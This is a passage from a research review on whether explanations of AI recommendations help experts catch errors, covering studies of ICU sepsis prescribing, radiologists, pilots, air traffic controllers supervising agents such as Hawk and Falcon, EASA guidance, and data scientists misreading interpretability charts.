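*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations changed what doctors prescribed and whether doctors' opinions of the explanations predicted their choices. The task was treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree widely about doses, and there is no agreed right answer.

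The 86 participants all worked, or had recently worked, in intensive care. Each saw 16 patient records on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For some patients they saw only the record, and for others they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each, and the researchers compared the doses different doctors chose for the same patient.

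The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five features (such as vital signs or test results) on which the patient was closest to the group's average. From this, doctors could see why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group needed a particular dose.

The table shows how far average doses differed from those that doctors chose with the record alone.

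| Added to the patient's record | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendations significantly changed the doses of both drugs, with or without an explanation, while other doctors' doses did not. Adding an explanation had no detectable further effect, although the experiment could have missed a small one. The figures measure the size of each change, not its direction, so a dose 50 ml above the usual one counts the same as a dose 50 ml below it. They do not show whether doctors made better choices or how far they moved towards the AI's doses.

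After the experiment, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5, with trainees averaging 2.2 and consultants 2.0. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not choose doses closer to the explained recommendations. Doctors' enthusiasm for AI before the experiment also did not significantly predict how closely they followed its advice.

Nagendran and colleagues found that ratings of usefulness did not predict compliance, and they conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to evaluate explanations. But an explanation can be useful because it gives a doctor a reason to reject bad advice. Several doctors said the listed features made no physiological sense, and a doctor who ignored a recommendation for that reason could reasonably call the explanation useful. Testing whether such ratings predict better decisions would require a task with known good and bad answers.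 The sonographers who dated pregnancies had such a task, and those who found the explanations helpful tended to have improved, though there were only ten participants.

Cabitza and colleagues did find a link between readers' ratings of the explanations and their tendency to change their diagnosis in response to the AI. Those readers rated each explanation as they saw it, whereas the intensive care doctors gave one overall rating at the end, which could hide differences between cases. As with the physicians who judged a language model's citations, readers may have rated the explanations higher because they agreed with the AI, rather than the reverse.

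### Where physicians looked

The same team then ran a more realistic experiment to find out whether physicians use explanations to catch dangerous advice (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). They put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. For each of six patients with sepsis, they assessed the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI's recommended doses on a large screen, and could then change their prescription.

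The AI was fictitious, and two of its six recommendations were dangerously high or low. Each recommendation came with four explanations:

- how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five most important facts about the patient
- three past cases that had most influenced the AI

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes stay still on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant in this small sample.

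Physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, apparently without relying more on the explanations. But the researchers used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so their content could not warn a physician that the dose had become dangerous. The experiment also cannot show how far explanations changed the doses, because all the physicians saw them. The recommendations themselves can affect prescribing. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a related simulation study, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

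Physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not match how much they looked at it. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated explanations in general 3.2 on average, but rated past cases, one of the four types of explanation, only 1.4. Yet they looked at the past cases about six times as much as chance would predict from the area the cases took up, the highest ratio of the four types. The past cases contained a lot of text, so physicians may have needed more time to read them.

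Attention therefore does not measure usefulness either. Eye tracking may be better suited to showing whether users go back to the patient's scan or record after reading an explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that ratings of trust and usefulness cannot show this.

### Clinicians want reasons when they disagree

One cause of the mismatch is that clinicians do not need an explanation for every case. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people working in HIV care after they tried a mock-up of a system that predicts when treatment will fail. One said they would open the explanation if the AI called a patient high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed with the AI. The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours also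 wanted explanations more when they disagreed with the AI, and explanations in the lung cancer study changed radiologists' confidence mainly in such cases.

A clinician can sincerely want explanations but use them for only a few patients. An explanation could do the most good or harm when the clinician and the system disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. Researchers should report these disagreements separately.

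Clinicians who are given an explanation may not use it to check the AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews by Naiseh and colleagues in which physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study by Naiseh's team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

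Some clinicians wanted explanations to help them choose an intervention, not to decide whether the prediction was right. One of the HIV clinicians said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. The mock-up used feature weights, which are risky to use this way because a feature can influence a prediction without causing the outcome. Arranging transport might be worthwhile anyway, but the weight does not show how much it would reduce the risk.

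### When the AI's reasons differ from the clinician's

Trust can fall when an explanation does not make sense to an expert. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 radiologists in the Netherlands assessed seven chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. All saw the nodules the AI had found, whether it classified each as malignant, and its confidence. Half also saw each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location, presented as the basis for the AI's assessment.

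Trust fell significantly during the experiment among radiologists who saw these explanations, but not among the others. Some noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with the same listed characteristics, and concluded that they still did not know how it reached its answers.

In a study by Ewals and colleagues, radiologists' trust in an AI system fell, but this did not significantly affect their behaviour. Radiologists in both groups changed their assessments about equally often after seeing the AI's advice. They were right to trust the system less, because its explanations came from two expert radiologists who had described the nodules by hand, and the model may have relied on something else. The fall in trust therefore shows that experts can notice when stated reasons fail to account for a system's answers. Ewals and colleagues also suggest that lower trust may have been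 appropriate because the model could be inconsistent.

The melanoma experiment allowed a more direct test of whether clinicians trust an AI more when its reasons match theirs. In the first round, before seeing any AI output, the clinicians had chosen the visual signs that supported their own diagnosis. The researchers compared these with the AI's signs using a score from 0 to 1:

overlap = 2 × number of shared signs / (number the clinician chose + number the AI chose)

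If a clinician chose two signs and the AI chose three, with one in common, the overlap would be 2/5, or 0.4.

When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. It was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. When the AI diagnosed a harmless mole, it often gave the reason that the mole was a "melanoma simulator", meaning one that looks like a melanoma. Many of the clinicians did not accept that reason, which may explain why the correlation was not positive for harmless moles.

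Clinicians also give different reasons for the same diagnosis. The average overlap between two clinicians' reasons was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians' reasons and the AI's, so clinicians may not have thought an unfamiliar reason was wrong. Trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 out of 10 when they did and 4.8 when they did not.

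Interviews in Australia support the same conclusion. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses two explanations of the same correct warning that a patient was about to deteriorate. The explanations came from two standard methods and listed different contributing factors. In one case, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the top factor, while the second omitted it.

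The clinicians preferred explanations that fitted their own reasoning, but most were not troubled by the discrepancy as long as the warning was accurate, since they would examine the patient anyway. That attitude is sensible when an alert is mainly meant to bring someone to the bedside. It is harder to apply when the explanation is supposed to help a clinician decide whether to believe the alert, because nobody yet knows whether the alert is accurate. The discrepancy also lets a developer make the same model seem more or less trustworthy by choosing a different explanation method.

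Clinicians can rate an explanation poorly because it exposes a flaw in the AI. In the lung cancer study, one kind of explanation showed that the AI relied on an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour. The radiologists often blamed the explanation instead of the AI's logic, and most of them liked this kind least. Baskerville and colleagues had built the flawed logic into their mock-up, but the same could happen with a real system. A developer who kept only the best-liked explanations might remove the ones that reveal errors.

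### Why higher trust is not in itself a success

The best argument for raising trust is that clinicians get no benefit from a system they refuse to use. In the melanoma experiment, seeing the AI's diagnosis without an explanation raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. If explanations persuaded more dermatologists to adopt such a system, patients could benefit even though the explanations improved no individual decision. Chanda and colleagues make this argument, but they measured trust during an experiment, not later use of the system.

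Adoption helps only if the system improves decisions, and greater trust can make its errors more harmful. In the same experiment, clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that clinicians detected errors better as their trust grew. By contrast, the Siemens factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps, while their trust in it hardly changed.

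Trust ratings would be more informative if researchers compared trust in right advice with trust in wrong advice. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the two, by raising trust in right advice, lowering trust in wrong advice, or both. An increase in average trust cannot show whether the gap has widened.

Decisions are a better measure still, because *R* and *W* show directly how well clinicians handle right and wrong advice.

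Both are harder to calculate when experts disagree about the right treatment, as they do for sepsis, but researchers can still score the quality of decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time, so they must have overruled or improved much of it, which a trust questionnaire could not have shown. The comparison does not show how well they would have done without AI, but the same scoring could test whether adding an explanation helps physicians reject more bad recommendations while keeping the good ones.

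## Do explanations help pilots and air traffic controllers at work?

Unlike radiologists studying a heatmap of an X-ray, pilots and air traffic controllers face a situation that changes while they think. Niermann, Küls and colleagues report in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)* that an airline crew can take up to 20 minutes to decide where to divert a flight. At a cruising speed of 450 knots, the aircraft covers 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) in that time. The airport that was the best choice at the start may by then be out of reach, and the crew may not notice that a better one has come within range.

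During those minutes, the crew also has to fly the aircraft, talk to air traffic control and deal with whatever caused the diversion. Pilots train to make such decisions in a fixed order, such as FORDEC (facts, options, risks, decision, execution, check). A tool that first recommends an airport starts at the fourth step, so the crew then has to go back through the first three.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Their software predicts conflicts, in which two aircraft will come too close, but does not suggest what to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in operation automates those decisions. The evidence on explanations for controllers therefore comes from simulators, and from people who do not normally receive advice from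 software.

An explanation takes time to read, but it can save time if people would otherwise have to gather the same information themselves. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* and concluded that explanations have to suit the urgency of the situation and the user's spare mental capacity.

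### A flight planner that made pilots check less

About ten years ago, NASA was developing software to help one person on the ground find airports for several aircraft in trouble. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested it on 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had flown more than 10,000 hours. The pilots acted as a type of ground dispatcher that airlines do not yet employ. Each pilot made 36 decisions, diverting six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios.

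The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. In two scenarios, pilots saw only the recommendation. In two others, they also saw the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%. In the last two, they saw that figure and the route, approach and landing factors behind it. In all six scenarios, pilots could look up the data behind a recommendation, but only by opening weather reports and airport charts through menus.

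In questionnaires, pilots reported the most trust when they saw the reasons and the least when they saw only the recommendation. According to the software's logs, pilots who saw only the recommendation checked the weather or charts behind it for 62% to 65% of aircraft, compared with 28% to 44% when they saw the success estimate.

The logs also record how often pilots looked at any other airport. The best option had at least an 80% chance of success for half the aircraft (low risk) and a 40% to 65% chance for the other half (high risk).

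| What pilots saw | Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| Recommendation and chance of success | 38% | 76% |
| Recommendation, chance of success and reasons | 37% | 78% |

Pilots who saw only the recommendation searched equally often whether the risk was low or high, so they apparently did not work out the risk from the raw data. Those who saw the estimate searched less when the risk was low and kept searching when it was high. This is a sensible way to divide attention among six aircraft, and it suggests that extra information can be worth the time it takes to read.

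However, the reasons seem to have contributed little, since pilots checked and searched about as much with the estimate alone as with both. The estimate is a chance of success, which is closer to a confidence score than to an explanation, so this experiment is weak evidence that explanations in the usual sense change what pilots do. The reasons also did not make the planner's method clear to everyone, as one pilot in a later interview suggested an improvement that was in effect the method the planner already used.

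The paper's abstract also states that pilots agreed with the planner more often when it was more transparent, but the results do not support this. Pilots followed between 73% and 95% of recommendations, and transparency made no significant difference. With so few pilots and such high agreement, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also could not show whether checking less did any harm, because the planner always recommended the option it calculated to be least risky.

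### Do controllers accept advice because it is explained or because it is familiar?

A controller usually has several safe ways to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. She can turn either one left or right, early or late, and she will have habits about which she chooses. So she might accept an AI system's advice because the explanation convinces her, or because she would have done the same anyway.

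In the MUFASA project, researchers first tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own strategy. The matching advice replayed the controllers' own earlier solutions in disguise, yet they rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. One possible reason is that controllers do not always solve the same problem in the same way. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that nine trainees also accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

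A later project, MAHALO, varied the explanation as well. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy, who averaged about 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged about 17. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised them to turn a particular aircraft when two were in conflict.

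Controllers received three kinds of advice. Personal advice was modelled on the controller's own solutions, group advice was modelled on those of the controllers as a group, and optimised advice was designed to give safe, short routes regardless of habits. Each piece of advice came with one of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close together, and the highest level also included text stating how far apart the solution would keep them. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation for each of two conflicts.

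Giving controllers more explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, they responded less favourably as the explanations became more detailed. The extra explanation did not appear to slow them down, although each run contained only one conflict and the agent did the routine work.

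Familiarity mattered more, but not consistently. Controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice in one of the Swedish conflicts, but agreed most with the optimised advice in one of the Italian conflicts. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which is a stronger claim than these mixed results support. The personal advice also only roughly imitated each controller's solutions, because the researchers had just six solutions from each controller for each conflict, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned and how much room they left.

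Controllers' responses to the advice were related to the distance they usually left between two passing aircraft. The researchers compared controllers whose usual distance was close to that of the optimised advice with controllers whose usual distance was further from it. In one Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the first group typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the second typically altered it by 2.6 nautical miles. This was one of 84 such comparisons, across seven measures, four sets of runs and three levels of explanation. Eleven were significant, where chance alone would produce about four.

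If the pattern is real, it supports part of the checking view. When controllers could see how much room a solution left, those who wanted a different amount changed it. But they were checking the advice against their preferences, not for errors, since none of it was deliberately wrong. Changing a safe solution to suit one's taste may take time without making anyone safer. Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should help controllers decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that designers should not expect controllers to agree more because they understand better.

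### Heatmaps and mental workload

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues measured workload more directly. They recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, and 10 students about to finish their training there. A program proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. One version showed only the new routes and the instructions to give. The other added a heatmap, with green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come within seven nautical miles of another.

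This heatmap showed alternatives to the advice, whereas those in medical imaging show what influenced a model. A controller could use it to see whether a flight could turn left instead of right, or what would happen if it turned later.

Participants wore headsets that recorded their brain activity, and the researchers used the recordings to calculate an index of mental workload. The index was lower with the heatmap than with the plain version (*p* = 0.034), for both experts and students. Participants were also more willing to use the tool with the heatmap (*p* = 0.048), but they did not expect it to improve their work more than the plain version would (*p* = 0.62).

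Both positive results are fragile because Cartocci and colleagues analysed one scenario per version for each person, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. Workload may have fallen because the heatmap made the proposal easier to check, or because controllers checked it less, as NASA's pilots did when they saw a reassuring estimate. The researchers did not test whether controllers followed good advice and rejected bad advice, which would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

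In interviews, experts ended up favouring the version without the heatmap because they feared that the colours would clutter the radar screen and hide critical information. Students generally preferred the heatmap. Participants thought the heatmap was more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. The study didn't measure clutter, but experienced controllers are well placed to judge what they need to see, and results from one scenario per version are too limited to dismiss their concern.

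Most of these experts had worked in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports and allows some time to plan. Tower controllers, who handle take-offs and landings, have much less time to read. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that colour-coded alerts might suit them better than a full heatmap.

### Controllers diagnose the mistakes of Hawk and Falcon

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which explanations exposed errors. Controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for the best combined plan for all the aircraft involved. Both come from Project Bluebird, a collaboration between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, the University of Exeter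 and the Alan Turing Institute.

For a selected aircraft, the display marked the others that the agent treated as relevant, meaning those that limited where the selected one could safely go. The researchers chose these terms because controllers already think in them. With Falcon, the display also showed the planned routes.

In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. The display let the controllers trace Hawk's behaviour to excessive caution about aircraft catching up with each other.

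In another case, they recognised a mistake but could not explain it. Hawk kept vectoring an aircraft (steering it by giving it headings) when a competent controller would have returned it to its own route. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," they said. They could tell that Hawk was wrong from their own knowledge of the job, not from anything on the display.

Falcon's display contained more information. The controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", even though they had no traffic of their own to manage.

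The controllers' trust fell when an agent repeated a mistake, so transparency was useful here without making them more favourable to the system. This is preliminary evidence that experts check reasons against what they know. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. Also, nobody watched the agents without the display, so some of the mistakes might have been just as obvious from the agents' instructions alone.

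The same project tests the agents much as NATS tests its trainees. Carvell and colleagues describe how instructors watch each agent handle three half-hour exercises from the basic training course and grade its safety, planning and control of traffic. Supporters of testing over explanation would approve, but the grades only show how good an agent is in general. The controllers who watched Hawk could say what was wrong with a particular decision.

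### Explaining the system before an emergency

If crews have no time for explanations in an emergency, designers could provide them earlier in the flight. Niermann and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), designed their airport assistant to do this. Throughout a normal flight, it shows the three best airports for a diversion on a tablet. Pilots can compare these with their own choice and see why the assistant ranks others higher. In an emergency, they select a medical, technical or land-immediately mode, which changes how much weight each factor gets. The assistant also takes into account how much traffic an airport can handle, which the tool in Zhang and colleagues' diversion experiment did not.

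The developers hope that if pilots use quiet flights to learn how the assistant works, they will not need to gather the same information by hand in an emergency. That is plausible, but on most quiet flights pilots would mainly learn that the assistant tends to agree with them, so they would come to trust it without much practice at recognising its mistakes.

Crews more readily accepted airports ahead of them, especially within about 30 degrees of their direction of flight, although the best airport may be behind. The assistant also favours airports ahead, because the aircraft keeps flying while the crew decides. This is a reasonable design, but pilots may be slow to question advice that matches what they already prefer.

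Eighteen airline pilots tried the interface in workshops and influenced its design. According to the paper's abstract, the assistant significantly reduces pilots' cognitive load, but the paper contains no measurements of cognitive load. The workshops provide evidence of what pilots want from such a tool, but not of how well they make decisions with it.

DLR has since tested a different assistant, AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed. It helps pilots follow instructions from air traffic control, make decisions in flight and prepare to land. According to DLR (2025), 21 commercial pilots flew three scenarios in a cockpit simulator in autumn 2025, each once with the assistant and once without. The researchers recorded the pilots' decisions, eye movements, workload and situational awareness. When DLR announced the study that November, the researchers had not yet analysed the data.

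One of the study's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. Comparing flights with and without the assistant cannot answer that, for the same reason that the medical experiments comparing explained AI with no AI could not isolate the effect of the explanations.

### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards explainability as part of what makes an AI system trustworthy, and its definition of explainability has become more demanding. The version that Theis and colleagues quoted in 2023 required understandable and relevant information on how a system reaches its results. By 2025, Cartocci and colleagues were quoting a version that also requires the information to be reliable, suitably detailed and given at the right time.

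EASA's main guidance is the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers two levels of AI, systems that assist people and systems that work with them. In a 2026 paper for the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA added that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. People need a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its failures.

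These documents are guidance, and the corresponding rules are still being prepared. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still working towards those specific requirements in September 2026.

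The emphasis on detail and timing fits what controllers said about clutter and about Falcon's plans. But there are almost no measurements that a regulator could use to specify how much detail a tower controller should see, or how many seconds a pilot can spare for an explanation.

### Wrong advice under real workload

A workable role for the human includes noticing when the system is wrong, but none of these experiments shows whether explanations help busy pilots or controllers do that. The NASA, MAHALO and Toulouse experiments were not designed to test wrong advice. Hawk and Falcon made real mistakes, but the participants had no other tasks. Pilots in the diversion experiment received a poor recommendation, to land at Hanover, but they were in no hurry, and every recommendation came with highlights, so there was no comparison without them.

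The gap may matter because an estimate that saves pilots' attention when the system is right could also make them less likely to catch its mistakes. Suppose the planner wrongly rated a dangerous runway as low-risk, and pilots could discover the mistake only by looking at other airports. If they behaved as they did in the NASA experiment, they would miss it at least 26% of the time with the recommendation alone and at least 62% of the time with the reassuring estimate. The experiment did not test this scenario, and something about a bad recommendation might have made the pilots suspicious.

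Simulators let researchers safely test whether explanations help pilots. For instance, they could give an AI flight planner an outdated weather report and compare crews who see its explanation with crews who see only its recommendation, while both handle radio calls and checklists. The tests would need full crews of two, not single pilots.

It is hard to run a study in which errors are as rare as they would be in service, because if each crew sees only one bad recommendation, the researchers need many crews. For example, if an explanation raised the share of crews who caught a single planted error from 50% to 70%, a study would need about 90 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cartocci and colleagues note that controllers are notoriously difficult to recruit because of their operational duties.

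## Does it matter whether engineers know the domain or know the AI?

Engineers who diagnose a fault or check a design usually have more time than a pilot in an emergency, but time helps only if they know what to check. Someone who knows the domain and someone who knows AI could each find problems that the other would miss. Suppose an AI system predicts that a pump's bearing will fail, and its explanation gives motor temperature the most weight and each of two vibration sensors very little. A maintenance engineer may know that the motor is hot because the pump has run at full load all week. A data scientist may know that two sensors measuring the same thing split the weight between them, so vibration may matter more than either sensor's weight suggests.

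Researchers have tested knowledge of AI more directly than knowledge of machines, mostly with people who build models or are learning to.

### Data scientists misread their own tools

If knowing AI protects people from misleading explanations, data scientists should be hard to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts explaining it. Six participants had a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to plot directly. The other five had a more complex model explained with SHAP feature weights. The researchers had planted common problems in the task and credited participants for any sign of confusion or suspicion about one.

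| Planted problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, to be used on people today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two overlapping columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

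On average, participants noticed fewer than half of the problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages made the model predict high incomes for people aged exactly 38, which should look odd to anyone. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

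The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels swapped, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, so they did not accept the charts entirely without question. But they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated it as more ready than not.

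Common knowledge about income sometimes made the charts more convincing. One person who saw charts with swapped labels found it sensible that education, marriage and race should predict a high income. Another, whose charts were correct, explained that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. An engineer could justify a faulty explanation of a pump in the same way, since someone who knows many causes of failure can think of a reason why almost any sensor would matter.

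People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. This is some evidence that experience is protective, but it is only a correlation. Because everyone in the survey saw charts, the survey also can't show whether the charts left people better or worse informed than they would have been without charts.

### Did the charts do harm?

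In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same income data and a model trained on them. One question asked which change to a person's details would turn a prediction of low income into one of high income. The 25 people without explanation tools answered 59.2% correctly. The other 94 each used one of four tools, and the four groups averaged between 40.9% and 44.2%.

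Practitioners with explanation tools did barely better than chance. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so random guessing would average 40%.

The charts alone may not have caused the errors. People without the tools spent an average of about 20 minutes on the questions, while the groups with tools averaged three to five. The people without tools also had hints and links that helped them produce their own explanations, and they wrote code and read the documentation more often. They may have done better because they had to work for an explanation, much as lay people caught more of an AI's errors when they had to think before seeing its advice. Interactive tools let users change a person's details and see how the prediction changes. Participants found them more tiring than static charts and were no more accurate with them.

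Practitioners with more prior experience were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer that looked right at a glance on the chart, but experience explained less than 10% of the variation in how often people did this. More experienced practitioners were no less likely to settle for an answer that merely seemed plausible.

### Students who trusted numbers they could not read

A background in AI can also lead people to see more in an explanation than it contains. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The two groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a boulder field and a river of lava to fetch food.

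All three robots made the same moves. One gave reasons in everyday language, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled Q-values, which are numbers that estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring. With labels, the numbers would show which move the robot rated highest, but not why.

The students ranked the robot with numbers as less understandable than the one that announced its moves, but more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. A few worked out that each number stood for a possible move. The online workers preferred the announcing robot on every measure except intelligence. Some took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was clever.

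So both groups read intelligence into the numbers. The students had an extra reason to do so, because they had learned in their training that numbers are useful for diagnosis. They had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method that produces Q-values.

The students' training did not make them wary of fluent text either. They ranked the robot that gave reasons above the other two on all five measures. Participants did not know that a separate program had written those reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud. However, they only ranked the robots and never had to decide whether to follow one, so the experiment does not show whether the reasons would have misled them.

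### Text misled one group and bar charts the other

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured the decisions of 283 online participants, who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. Seventy-two participants saw no explanation, 74 saw highlighted data, 74 read a text and 63 saw a bar chart. All the explanations showed feature weights, and ChatGPT wrote the texts from those weights.

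The table shows how often people gave up their own answer when the AI disagreed with it. Switching was a mistake when the AI was wrong.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| No AI experience, all conditions | 51.0% | 40.2% |
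| AI experience, all conditions | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience were harder to persuade and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. But with bar charts, they switched more often when the AI was wrong. Bar charts are the format that people who work with data know best, and that familiarity may have made the charts convincing, as numbers were for the AI students.

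The contrast between 73.3% and 36.9% is less reliable than it looks. Spillner and colleagues do not report how many participants had AI experience, but their averages imply that only about a fifth of the relevant decisions came from people without it. If those people were spread evenly across the conditions, about 15 of the 74 who read texts had no AI experience. Each participant saw four wrong suggestions, so the 73.3% would rest on 60 decisions at most. The researchers found that texts changed experienced people's minds significantly less, but that test combined right and wrong advice, and they did not test wrong advice separately.

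One of ChatGPT's texts cited the unemployment rate when a student enrolled as a sign of a stable economy, which might have helped the student find part-time work. The feature weight showed only that the rate had influenced the prediction. ChatGPT added the link to a stable economy and part-time work. Someone who understands feature weights could recognise that addition, while a student adviser could judge whether part-time work helps students graduate or takes time from their studies.

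### Engineers who know the domain

The best evidence on industrial workers who know the product still comes from the Siemens factory inspectors, but they could compare boards with a picture of a faultless one. Engineers who diagnose faults or choose designs rarely have a similar reference.

Software engineers reviewing code also know the material they are judging. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers trusted an AI reviewer significantly more with full explanations (an average of 3.99 out of 5) than with little or no explanation (3.41). As with clinicians, higher trust does not show that they made better decisions.

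*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) concerns operators of a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The study records their decisions before and after they see an explanation, so the researchers can score responses to good and bad advice separately. Studies of fault diagnosis and design need the same measures.

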